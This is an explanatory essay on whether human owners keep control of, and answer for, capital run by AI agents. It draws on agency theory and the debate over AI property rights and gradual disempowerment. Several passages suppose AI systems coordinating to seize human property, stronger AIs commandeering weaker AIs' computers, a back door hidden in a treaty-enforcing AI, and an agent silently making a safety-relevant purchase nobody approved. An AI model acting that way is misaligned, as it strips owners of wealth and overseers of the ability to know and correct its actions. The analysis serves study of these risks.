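# Human owners of capital and accountability for the AI systems that act for them

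## Ownership, control and accountability when AI does the work

Capital is anything people own that produces an income, such as factories, warehouses, land, patents and shares. Its owner is whoever holds legal title to it, directly or through shares or a fund. Owners of large fortunes seldom run them alone. They hire managers, brokers and clerks. Economists and lawyers have long studied what owners give up by hiring others and who pays when the people they hire do harm.

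An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited supervision, using tools, accounts or money. A company can give such agents the buying, pricing and investing that employees used to do. The owner keeps legal title to the capital, but it is less certain whether the owner still controls what happens to it and who should answer for the harm the agents cause.

In an invented case, a woman owns all the shares of a holding company, which owns a building materials wholesaler, some warehouses and a portfolio of securities. The company has a director and a few staff, but several hundred AI agents do the daily work. Some order stock, some set prices, and some invest spare cash. The company rents them from a provider, the firm that builds the underlying AI model and runs it on its own computers. The company is the deployer, the party that puts the agents to work. On an ordinary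 day, no human decides any particular order, price or trade.

### What ownership consists of

An owner receives the income that remains after the firm pays its suppliers, employees, lenders and taxes, and she may sell her claim to that income. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, cite both rights from a definition of the capitalist firm by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. A further right is harder to see because it appears only in situations that contracts don't cover.

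Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built their theory on that further right, which economists call a residual control right. It is the right to decide how an asset is used in every case that contracts and law leave open. Such cases always exist because writing a contract for every possible event would cost too much. In their example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. News then arrives that would make another print run profitable, but the contract doesn't cover one, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print. The right has limits. For example, a lender who holds a machine as collateral may be able to block its sale. Within those limits, Grossman and Hart all but equate ownership with the power to exercise control.

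The right to decide what a contract leaves open is worth money. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant's owner who builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Years later the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract does not mention it. The mine's owner may supply the dirtier coal, which is cheaper to dig, and can demand a high price for cleaner coal because hauling it from another mine would be expensive. If the plant's owner had bought the mine beforehand, he could have ordered the cleaner coal and dismissed a manager who refused. Hart adds that buying the mine would achieve little if nobody could replace its manager.

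The woman's company is in the same position with its agents as the power plant. It owns the warehouses but rents the agents. Unless the rental contract specifies otherwise, the provider decides which requests the model will refuse and when to update or retire it. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) uses the power of dismissal to distinguish owning a firm from buying its services. An owner can dismiss individual workers, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. This distinction was meant for human workers and fits rented software imperfectly, because the director can shut down a single pricing agent. But the replacement will run on the same model, so if the fault is in the model, the company must bargain with the provider or leave it.

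All of these models assume that an owner can see what the contract left out, which matters a good deal once software makes the decisions. Grossman and Hart suppose that the parties have the same information and that both can see the gap by the time a decision is due. They also assume that buying a firm does not by itself let the buyer observe anything new. Their theory therefore settles who may decide about a missing clause, but does not cover an owner who never learns that the clause was missing.

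### Title without control

Owners gave up control long before AI agents existed. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) distinguished ownership (having an interest in an enterprise), control (having power over it) and management (acting for it), which people often conflate in everyday speech. For example, a child who inherits a business owns it but has almost no power over it, because a guardian with little stake in the business controls it.

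His most striking case was the railway empire of the Van Sweringen brothers, who held a controlling stake in a company that held a controlling stake in another, and so on down to the railways. At each level, outside investors supplied about half the money or more but got no control. By 1930 an investment of less than $20 million gave the brothers control of eight major railways with combined assets of over $2 billion. More than 99 per cent of the money invested in the system belonged to people with no say in running it.

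Where shareholders are numerous and each holds little, nobody has enough votes to choose the board, so the managers in effect choose it themselves. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means (1932) compared the investor in a large company, who gives up control of his wealth, to the craftsman who gave up control of his labour when he went to work in a factory. The investor may end up as a mere recipient of "the wages of capital".

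Historians have since questioned how general the separation of ownership and control was. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, review the challenges, including Clifford Holderness's finding that most American public companies in his sample had large shareholders. They conclude that ownership and control never fully separated in the United States, but that Berle and Means's thesis is still a valid starting point.

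For the woman with the holding company the more useful part of this history is the exception. Means counted the Ford Motor Company, which Henry Ford and his family owned outright, as a case where ownership and control lay in the same hands. She holds all her company's shares, as the Fords did. Nobody can outvote her. If she loses control, the loss will occur further down, between the company and the work, where Means saw no difficulty for an owner of Ford's kind. (Even Ford, he noted, did not strictly own any factories: the company owned them, and the family owned the company.)

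Residual control rights therefore need a companion term, effective control, which is the practical ability to know what an asset is doing and to change it. Grote, Parker and Crowston use a similar test from psychology in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, where a person has control of a situation when she understands what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. A shareholder can have every right in the company's articles and still lack control by that test.

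### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling gave economists a way to measure the cost of this problem. Adam Smith had described it in 1776, in a passage about company directors that they quote at the start of their article. He wrote that people who manage other people's money will not watch over it as they would their own.

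The cost has three parts, which an example with made-up figures will show. Suppose that, before AI agents, the woman hired a manager for the wholesale business. If he made every decision as she would wish, the business would earn $1,000,000 a year. Left to himself, he would cost her $150,000 of that by spending on a grand office, taking afternoons off and overpaying a friend for timber.

- She pays an auditor $30,000 a year. This is the monitoring cost.
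- The manager pays $10,000 for a guarantee that compensates her if he steals. This is the bonding cost, which the agent incurs to make himself trustworthy.
- His decisions still depart from her wishes, and that costs her $60,000. This is the residual loss.

Agency costs are the sum, $100,000, compared with $150,000 if the owner takes no precautions. A second auditor who cost $30,000 and prevented another $20,000 of waste would not be worth hiring. A sensible owner therefore stops well short of full control, and not knowing everything her manager does is no sign that something has gone wrong.

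Monitoring, in Jensen and Meckling's sense, includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching. Fama and Jensen (1983) expect many kinds of organisation to have a further safeguard, which separates the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and check them. In the holding company, the agents would propose and carry out decisions, and the director would approve and check them.

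### What changes when the agent is an AI system

An AI agent has no use for a grand office or free afternoons, draws no salary, and has no friends among suppliers to favor. The residual loss should therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller, and this is a good part of the case for using AI agents. But some of the remedies used with human agents don't work on AI agents. Pay policy can't influence a system that earns nothing, and an agent without property can't put up a guarantee, though its provider might offer one. Hart and Moore's mechanism is also weaker. In their account, workers serve the owner's interest partly because she can later deny them access to the assets they need to earn a living, and an AI agent has no living to lose. Owners can still use budget limits, operating rules and inspection.

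Researchers disagree about whether AI systems may come to pursue ends of their own. Two difficulties arise even if they never do.

One gap is in specification. Instructions to an agent, like contracts, are incomplete because nobody can foresee and describe every case. Suppose the director tells the purchasing agents to cut the cost of stock by five per cent without letting any item run out. An agent finds a new supplier of scaffolding clamps at a much lower price. The clamps have no safety certificates, which the instruction did not mention. An experienced human buyer would probably stop and telephone the director, out of trade custom or fear for his job. The agent does whatever its training has disposed it to do, and places the order. The decision to accept uncertified clamps legally belonged to the company, but the agent made it before anyone there knew there was a decision to make.

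The other is a gap in information. Every principal knows less than her agent about the work, but the gap is larger here. If 300 agents each take 100 decisions a day, they take 30,000 in total. A person who checked one a minute for eight hours would get through 480, or 1.6 per cent. Each decision also rests on material she has not read, such as suppliers' messages, market prices and the output of other agents. She can ask a human manager why he changed supplier and judge his answer. With an AI agent, even a complete record of what it did may not show why. Opacity is the condition in which the people responsible cannot reconstruct why a decision came out as it did.

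Scholars disagree about how much of that opacity is unavoidable. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that the difficulty of interpreting AI models complicates an agent's ordinary duty to disclose. But they think people overstate the technical obstacle, since a firm can reveal a good deal about even the most inscrutable system, such as what data it was trained on and how often it errs. In their view, much of the opacity is deliberate, and firms defend it by appealing to trade secrets or to the risk that outsiders will game the system. If Cofone and Strandburg are right, better contracts and disclosure rules could narrow the information gap considerably. Their principal is the public, though, and their agents are the companies that build and use the systems. On that reading, the woman's company is on both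 sides of the information gap, because the provider may withhold what the company needs to know, and the company may withhold the same things from its customers.

### Accountability and the rules of liability

Suppose a builder buys the clamps, the scaffold gives way and he is badly hurt. Accountability for his injury requires that others can identify someone who answers for it, make them explain, and make them pay or stop. The second and third requirements come from a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, which Grote and colleagues quote. Under this definition, an actor owes an account to a forum, such as an employer, a regulator or a court, which can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. The definition assumes the actor is known, but with AI systems one often has to find the actor first, because data suppliers, model companies, intermediaries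 and users have all had a part in the result. Grote and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands".

The builder's lawyer could easily identify the company, but she might have great difficulty identifying a person responsible. The director wrote the instruction, the provider trained the model, and a clerk may have clicked "approve" on a batch of 900 orders. The director can use a log to prove that an agent bought the clamps, but he may be unable to explain why it accepted them without certificates.

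Control and accountability can also fall to different people. Grote and colleagues distinguish being accountable for something one cannot influence from having influence without being accountable. They point out that the two cases may be linked, when whoever has control passes the blame to someone who has none. The clerk with the 900 orders is an obvious candidate for such blame. They expect risks to fall when people's accountability matches their control. This is a theoretical proposition, and some of the evidence for it comes from studies of ordinary workplaces, which found that accountability strains employees less when they have more say over their own work.

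Courts compel payment through rules of liability. Under negligence, the builder recovers only from someone who failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Under vicarious liability, the company pays for a wrong done by someone acting for it, even if the company itself was not at fault. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused, whether or not it took care. Limited liability, by contrast, caps what the woman can lose as a shareholder at the money she put into the company. If the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay, the builder does not recover the full amount.

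These rules developed for people who act for one another. Jensen and Meckling call a company a legal fiction, a point where many contracts meet, and people have always made its decisions. When software makes the decisions, a court will often need an extra step called attribution, in which it treats the AI system's act as the act of a person or company.

### Where the views divide

People who have thought about cases like this one hold four main views. Some believe that ownership is enough because, as long as the law protects the woman's title, she can withdraw her money, change provider or replace the director, and the agents remain her instruments however clever they become. Others believe that she will lose control while keeping her title, until she resembles Means's child with a guardian, rich but without power.

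The remaining two views are more about accountability than control. The first is that human principals must answer for what their AI systems do, because they chose to use the systems and take the profit. The second is that AI-run entities must pay for harm from their own assets. One such proposal is the A-corp, a legal entity that identified humans own and AI systems run, and that an injured person could sue. People can hold either view whether or not they expect owners to keep control. For example, someone who expects owners to lose control may still want them to compensate the injured.

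Four questions of fact and law divide these camps. The first is whether owners can know what their AI systems are doing, given that they can read only a small part of it. The second is whether owners can redirect, stop or replace systems their business has come to depend on. Anyone who trusts in ownership needs both answers to be yes, at least for owners who make an effort. The third is whether a court or regulator can trace an opaque decision to a person. If it usually cannot, a duty on human principals will need some basis other than proof of what a particular person did. The fourth is whether liability changes anyone's behaviour when nobody foresaw the harm. A director who never imagined that an agent would buy uncertified clamps had no reason to guard against that purchase in particular. The threat of damages could only have made him warier of handing over the purchasing at all.

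## The view that legal ownership will keep humans in command

People who trust in ownership argue that a good legal order lets people live safely beside others who are stronger and cleverer and who want different things. They do not usually promise that owners will understand their machines. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument for law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked his students what sort of robots they would like in future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones with lower status than people. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that it was important to give robots the right values. Hanson thought both groups should have focused on law instead.

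Hanson pointed out that someone who has to emigrate wants a country where her skills earn something, goods are cheap and nobody robs her. She does not look for stupid and sickly inhabitants, or choose by how they answer surveys about values. Hanson would choose robots on the same grounds. While they are not much more capable than people, he would want them as productive as possible and law-abiding enough to trade with. Once they are vastly more capable, people have few skills left to sell, and the better comparison is with choosing where to retire. A retiree needs her neighbours to respect her savings, whatever else they care about. If robots respect humanity's savings, Hanson expects this "retirement income" to buy people a comfortable place in a very rich world, though not a central one.

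Hanson adds the condition that robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, and his argument depends almost entirely on it. Robots that robbed the retirees under a shared law would weaken the rule that protects their own belongings, but if a separate law covered humans, robots could drop it and lose nothing. Hanson does not explain why robots would keep to one law once humans have nothing to offer, and one of his remarks suggests how they might abandon it. He grants that people in a democracy might worry about large numbers of immigrants, who could vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper. In his retirement comparison, the robots are the majority and the humans are the foreigners, so the robots might be able to overturn the law that protects humans.

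*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, defends the search for shared values on the grounds that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson's standard is easier to meet, though. He argued in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look, talk and act differently, and that others need only be similar enough to us to use these methods. By that standard, the pricing agents in the woman's building materials business need not care about her, as long as they respect her legal ownership.

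### Why AIs might protect human title

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the reason that Hanson left out. AIs with property would have reason to protect everybody's title, because their own would depend on the same rules. Assadi, who is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, would let AIs earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own shares, land or bonds. He proposes this for later models whose goals persist from one situation to the next, not for models like Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from late 2025. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, but as Assadi reads them, they expect AIs to keep buying human labour, while he assumes that humans may become pure rentiers, who live off what they own and do no useful work.

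His main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. They hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks it matters more that they know everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. He cites War Communism as an example of what happens when legal ownership collapses. Under this Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, the state took over industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. He told Daniel Filan on episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent.

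There was a civil war at the time, so the policy cannot account for all of that. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who were growing the food and running the factories. Taking property from owners who do no work would be different, and Assadi needs several more premises to show that AIs would fear it as much.

The argument requires that AIs can own property and use it for their own goals. Assadi argues that even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them, and would weigh that against the risks of a revolution. The argument fails if governments never grant AIs these rights, and it may also fail if companies succeed in building obedient AIs. On AXRP, Filan asked why anyone would pay to train an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi answered that companies would train AIs to hand most of the money back willingly, or might hold a stake in what the AIs earn.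 But an AI that gives its wages away saves little and so has little to lose in a revolution. Assadi replies that AIs' values will drift over the generations. Alignment, meaning that an AI has the goals its developers intended, would keep humans safe at first, and property rights would protect them later. For this to work, the later AIs would need to have built up a stake in the system before their values drifted far.

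Assadi's argument also requires that no single AI be strong enough to do without the others, since a lone superintelligence would have no fellow owners to alarm. Such an AI could emerge if AI research sped itself up explosively. Assadi takes a test for this from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research done each day. If *r* is 2, each doubling of cumulative effort takes half as long as the one before, and progress accelerates explosively. If *r* is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress slows. Assadi thinks recent history makes a value above 1 about as likely as not. But chips and outside data were also growing in those years and could not keep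 up with a sudden explosion, so he puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy. If the chance is higher than he estimates, his argument covers fewer of the possible futures than he thinks.

The weakest premise is probably that AIs would see themselves in the humans' position. Filan suggested on AXRP that AIs could draw an obvious line between those who do useful work and those who don't, and rob only the second group. Assadi asked him to imagine three classes of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. Class A works today, but newer models will one day make it as useless as the humans. It will still have savings then, so a rule that allowed the useless to be robbed would threaten it. Even AIs in class C that never expected to become obsolete might refrain from robbing the humans, because the frightened weaker AIs could strike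 or demand higher pay.

Filan then supposed that the strongest AIs did 60 per cent of the work and the weaker ones 40. The strongest could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves there, whereas human conquerors cannot fill seized land with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be best for some repetitive jobs. AIs have no retirement to protect if upgrades can keep them useful for ever. Assadi wondered why humans could not be upgraded too, but Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because designers can build them for that purpose.

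The view also depends on AIs finding it hard to agree on another rule, such as property for AIs only. Assadi relies on bargaining theory, in which even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree because they cannot safely reveal their strength or cannot bind their future selves. Neural networks are opaque, so AIs could not make their promises fully credible by showing one another their code. If several AIs jointly built another AI to enforce a treaty, one of them could hide a back door in it. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans do, though not perfectly. It is hard to say how well they could coordinate before human ownership was no longer secure, and joining once to seize human property might take less trust than keeping a lasting treaty.

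Finally, the AIs must stand to lose more than they gain from seizing human property. Suppose humans own 40 per cent of all property and AIs own 60, and that a seizure creates a chance *q* that the AIs later lose everything in the same way. Seizing the humans' share changes the AIs' expected holdings from 60 to 100 × (1 − *q*), which is a gain as long as *q* is below 40 per cent. If the seizure does no economic damage, this threshold always equals the human share. When humans own 1 per cent, a risk of just over 1 per cent is enough to make theft a losing choice. When they own 95 per cent, the AIs gain on average unless they are almost certain to lose everything later. Economic damage adds to the deterrent. If the seizure shrank all wealth by a fifth, the 40 per cent threshold would drop to 25. On this reasoning, human owners are safest when they have little worth taking, and a large human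 fortune is harder to protect.

### What owners could do with their money

Secure legal ownership is more useful if money buys results, and money will arguably buy them more easily after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any work humans are paid for. A rich person today can easily order machinery but has difficulty hiring talented people. She may be unable to judge talent unless she has some herself. The best people are also rare, and many of them care more about their own ideas than about the salary she offers. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has still achieved far more.

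AI workers would shift power from labour to capital because they can be copied. Once one AI researcher or buyer has done well, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a thousand more without assessing and recruiting each one. The owner of a holding company might once have spent a year finding a good timber buyer for one warehouse. With AI, she could have the same buyer working in all her warehouses within a day.

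The argument from legal ownership is stronger for people who own capital than for humans in general. Most people's bargaining power comes from their work, and they would lose that power if AI replaced them. Owners would still have to find out which AI is best, and testing may get harder as the systems improve.

A related claim is that aligned agents would cost owners less than human managers do. The manager in the earlier example cost the woman $100,000 a year in auditing, guarantees and decisions she would not have made. An AI agent that shared her aims would make few such decisions, and she could learn a good deal about the other copies by testing one. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), also note that it may be much easier to get AIs than humans to commit to a given policy. They expect investing genius to stop mattering, because AIs will give equally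 good advice to everyone with the same budget for it.

This claim depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is "aligned". An agent that shares its principal's aims has a small residual loss almost by definition, so the main concern is the cost of producing such an agent and checking that it is aligned. Part of that cost shifts to the provider, where the owner cannot easily see it. Copying an agent also spreads its mistakes. If a copied AI buyer has a fault that makes it overpay for timber, the fault appears in every warehouse at once, whereas a bad human manager overpays in only one business.

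### What Trammell and Patel forecast

Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* is about how wealth would be divided among humans if human owners kept everything, though people often cite it in this debate as a prediction that they would. The paper starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit on concentration. Extra capital would stay useful, and capital's share of income, historically between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries, would rise to 100 per cent.

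Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They suppose that if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Since the rich tend to save more and can get into better investments, inequality could keep rising above 0.95. Nearly everything would end up with the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or their heirs, especially those who saved most and invested for the long run.

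The forecast assumes that AI makes the world more stable, so that wars and spendthrift heirs no longer break up fortunes. It also assumes that the rich do not become unusually generous and that governments do not impose a steep worldwide tax on capital, which is the remedy Trammell and Patel favour. They say they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth, and they offer no argument that legal ownership would survive. In *Dos Capital* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz lists further assumptions that he thinks they leave unstated, including that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they can still make sensible investment decisions when AIs outthink them, and that private property claims hold at any scale and for ever. He agrees that the conclusion follows by "basic math" if all the assumptions hold. Trammell and Patel's essay is therefore not evidence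 that human ownership will last.

Trammell and Patel's scenario also fits badly with Assadi's argument, although both have humans living off capital. In their scenario, people own the robots and practically everything else, while AIs own nothing and so have nothing to lose if property law collapses. Assadi's AIs hold back because they own property themselves. Anyone who wants both the human fortunes Trammell and Patel describe and the safety Assadi describes has to explain how AIs could own enough to care about property rights while humans own nearly everything.

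### Objections to relying on title

Mowshowitz collects several sharp reactions to the essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, asked why anyone assumes superintelligent AIs would care about rights that human legal systems grant. He compared relying on those rights to writing an ownership claim on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added that property has not historically survived changes of this size.

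Assadi replies to Yudkowsky that property law does not rest on human instinct. Hunter-gatherers made skilled hunters share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused. Secure title came later, because it lets large numbers of strangers make plans, and AIs that deal with one another would need something similar. This gives AIs a reason to have some system of property, but it does not show that the system would include the titles humans hold now.

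On history, Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some royal houses that predated British rule kept their lands until 1948. He concedes that Tasmania is a plausible case in which total expropriation benefited the colonisers, since they found no authorities to bargain with. He infers from such cases that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a powerful society of AIs, and much safer if AIs grew up gradually inside human institutions. He expects the gradual course because AIs' skills are so uneven. The models of late 2025 could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. That unevenness would have to last long enough for AIs to save, invest and come to depend on courts, and evidence from one year's models cannot establish whether it will.

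Mowshowitz's objection is harder to answer because it doesn't require property law to collapse. He expects that if humans did not lose their wealth fast enough by other means, AIs would coordinate to seize it while respecting the property of other AIs. He says this has often happened to groups that held much of the wealth but little power, though he names no cases. Assadi doubts that AIs would side together against humans. He argues that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that alliances of humans and AIs seem as likely as a league of AIs against everyone else. Giving AIs rights would also remove their most obvious shared grievance.

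One of Assadi's own examples supports the opposing view. The American government under Andrew Jackson took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them. Assadi regards this as a damaging mistake, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars got worse. But that damage arose in dealings with other tribes. Settlers went on buying and selling land among themselves, since they had no reason to think the government would treat them as it had treated the Cherokees.

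His proposal also starts by abolishing human ownership of AI. Asked on AXRP what humans would own, he said "basically anything except AI", and compared the change to the end of slavery. He expects property rights in everything else to stay secure afterwards. If so, some property can be seized without making the remaining owners fear for theirs, and he would need to show that this would not also be true of taking wealth from idle humans.

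Filan pressed a comparison with animals, which humans rob and kill without worrying about the precedent. Assadi replied that nobody can make an ant understand an offer, whereas AIs can talk to people. He prefers to compare humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is safe from Amazon even though he understands nothing about its corporate structure. This example is less reassuring than it looks, because the seller lives under a state that Amazon does not control and his customers want what he sells. Filan also pointed out that people eat pigs even though pigs would plainly rather not die. When Assadi said that most people have never thought about how stronger successors might treat them, Filan said his impression was that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk.

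The business analyst Ben Thompson raises a different doubt in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026). He finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities remaining under human control and subject to property law as understood in 2025. He considers an AI that nobody can control more realistic, and if abundance came instead, he would expect ideas about property to shift considerably. A defender of ownership can reply that property law has always changed. Assadi observes that it differed between the Roman Republic, Song China and eighteenth-century Britain, and he expects AIs to inherit whatever descends from the present system. This reply answers the charge of naivety but concedes part of what an owner would want, because the law can change what a title entitles her to even if she keeps the title. The heavy capital tax that Trammell and Patel recommend would be such a change,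 and Mowshowitz calls such taxation the "nice" case of not respecting private property.

It is unclear who would enforce legal title against someone strong enough to ignore it. In defending the prospects of democracy, Trammell and Patel suggest that people can have power through their ability to destroy things, even when nobody needs them to produce anything. Jan Kulveit, who studies how humans might lose influence to AI, objected in a comment below the essay that engineered viruses threaten humans far more than they threaten states run on machines. A state would also have good reason to want fewer people at large if its population had such weapons.

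Human owners could also fall behind without any theft. Suppose the woman and an AI each own the same amount and earn 20 per cent a year. The AI reinvests everything, while she spends a tenth of her income, so her wealth grows by 18 per cent a year. After a hundred years the AI has more than five times as much as she does. Trammell and Patel apply this logic to thrifty and spendthrift families. Mowshowitz applies it to AIs, and concludes that if the law lets them own capital they will end up with all of it, even if everyone respects humans' property rights. She would still be vastly richer than when she started, and Hanson promised his retirees nothing more than that.

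### Keeping wealth and directing its use

Much of this debate conflates two claims, that owners will keep their wealth and that they will decide what it does. Assadi's argument, if it is sound, supports only the first. It gives AIs a reason not to take the woman's shares and, because her title includes the right to vote them, a reason to count her votes. It gives them no reason to tell her that a supplier's clamps lack safety certificates, or to run the business in a way she could follow and correct. Taking her shares might alarm other owners, but leaving her uninformed would not, since stock markets have worked for a century with shareholders who know very little about the companies they own.

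Under his proposal she would have less legal control over the work than she has now. Today her company rents its agents and can switch them off. If AIs had the right to refuse work and to keep their wages, the company would have to hire them, and they could resign. It would own the warehouses and perhaps the computers, but not the agents that do the buying and set the prices.

Trammell and Patel also describe how owners could keep their wealth by giving up control of it. They argue that the fortunes that last longest will belong to owners who bind themselves and their descendants to save. Family trusts already leave money to heirs without letting them spend it quickly, and AI agents could make such arrangements much stricter if they commit to a policy more firmly than human trustees do. The woman's grandchildren might then own a vast portfolio that still follows her instructions after her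 death, and receive an income from it with no say in the investments. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel imagine an economy in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs compete to use it. People would get cash and make decisions about consumption and politics, but none about production.

Of the arguments for ownership, only those about copied talent and cheaper agents directly concern whether owners stay in command. An owner who can turn money into results through agents that share her aims does direct her capital, but only if she knows what results she wants and can tell whether she got them. If the woman disliked what her company was doing but could not say what was wrong, she could still sell her shares and buy into another company, but the same kind of agents would be running that one too.

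## The view that control will slip away while title remains

A shareholder who can't follow what her company does may still collect dividends, and many rich people would settle for that. Some writers doubt that she could rely on the dividends for long. They expect owners to keep legal title but lose their influence and most of their share of the economy, without any theft or revolution.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats held most of the capital of their time, which was land, and largely controlled politics. They seemed well placed to own the new economy too, because factories, canals and railways needed huge investments. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, in many countries peacefully. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Millidge's comparison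 and argues more broadly that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small, sensible decisions to let AI do more.

### How owners could fall behind

The first of the five mechanisms Millidge describes is a change in what counts as capital. Farm yields were well known and varied little. Factories and mines were riskier but paid much better and could grow much larger, so industrialists who started with little overtook landowners who started with a great deal. In an AI economy the valuable things may be computing power, AI systems and kinds of property that don't exist yet. The warehouses of the woman who owns the building materials business could then lose importance as farmland did. Owning a lot of the old capital may even be a handicap, because switching is costly and the new businesses are hard to understand.

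Millidge argues that the obvious defence, owning a little of everything, is hard to achieve because index funds hold today's large listed companies, while most of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from new firms. Nobody can buy shares in every start-up, even in Silicon Valley alone. The best new firms may not need outside money either. Many early industrialists, for example, borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits.

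Owners also lose value to the parties they deal with. Suppose three AI-run trading firms want to rent warehouse space from the woman's company, and would pay up to $12,000, $9,000 and $5,000 a month. If the company knew these figures, it could charge each firm its maximum and collect $26,000. It doesn't, so it sets a single rent. The most profitable one is $9,000, which brings in $18,000 from two tenants and leaves one of them with $3,000 a month that it would have been willing to pay. That tenant can save the money and eventually buy its own warehouse. Millidge thinks landlords lost little this way before industrialization, because they could predict what a field would yield and farmers had nowhere else to go. They could not judge what a factory on the same land would earn. He expects humans to know just as little about a new AI economy, so he thinks they would lose value to AI systems even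 if they began with all the capital and bargained as a single monopolist.

Fast growth makes old holdings matter less. If the woman's property doubles in value while the economy grows tenfold, her share of the economy falls by four fifths. Growth also creates new fortunes more quickly, so gradual losses of control add up sooner.

Millidge's last mechanism is that managers know more than investors do. He thinks that investors' rights in practice protect them mainly against the worst abuses, and that AI managers would widen the gap in knowledge by working in the industries investors understood least. He therefore suspects that people could lose practical control well before they lost most of their wealth.

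His other four mechanisms move wealth from old owners to new ones. If AI systems could not legally own anything, the new owners would be other people, as they were in the Industrial Revolution. Only the managers' advantage explains how an owner could keep her title and wealth but lose control.

### What a small leak adds up to

Millidge argues that owners would need to capture practically all new value to keep their position, because even small losses compound. Suppose that 1 per cent of the original owners' holdings passes permanently to AI systems in each round of investment. After *n* rounds the owners hold 0.99 to the power *n* of the total, which is 36.6 per cent after 100 rounds. If 5 per cent passes each round, they hold 7.7 per cent after 50 rounds.

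A round is roughly the time it takes one generation of businesses to replace the last, and Millidge expects it to shorten as growth speeds up. A hundred rounds would take a thousand years if each lasted ten years, but a little over eight years if each lasted a month. He also guesses that existing owners today capture less than half of new value, but he gives no data for this.

The result depends heavily on whether the leak comes out of the owners' capital or only their income. The calculation above takes 1 per cent of everything the owners have. In the example of the warehouse tenants, the leak came only out of the owner's income. If AI systems take 1 per cent of the growth on human-owned capital, and all capital grows by 10 per cent a round, the original owners still have a 91 per cent share after 100 rounds. Their share still shrinks geometrically, as Millidge claims, but so slowly that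 the loss would hardly matter to anyone alive at the start.

A difference in returns can do more to reduce the human share of capital. Suppose humans own 99 per cent of all capital, AI-run capital is the other 1 per cent, and each side reinvests everything it earns. If the annual rate of return on AI-run capital is higher by *g*, compounded continuously, the human share after *t* years is 99 / (99 + e^(*gt*)).

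| AI advantage in yearly return | Human share after 50 years | Years until humans own only half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 97.3% | 230 |
| 5 percentage points | 89.0% | 92 |
| 10 percentage points | 40.0% | 46 |

Humans thus keep nearly everything for a lifetime if the advantage is modest, but are dispossessed within about two generations if it is large. A 10-point advantage lasting half a century is a lot to assume, because human owners could presumably hire the same AI systems to invest for them, which would remove most of the difference. The difference would persist only if something held human owners back, such as the cost of supervising their agents, rules that shut them out of the best investments, or agents that served them badly.

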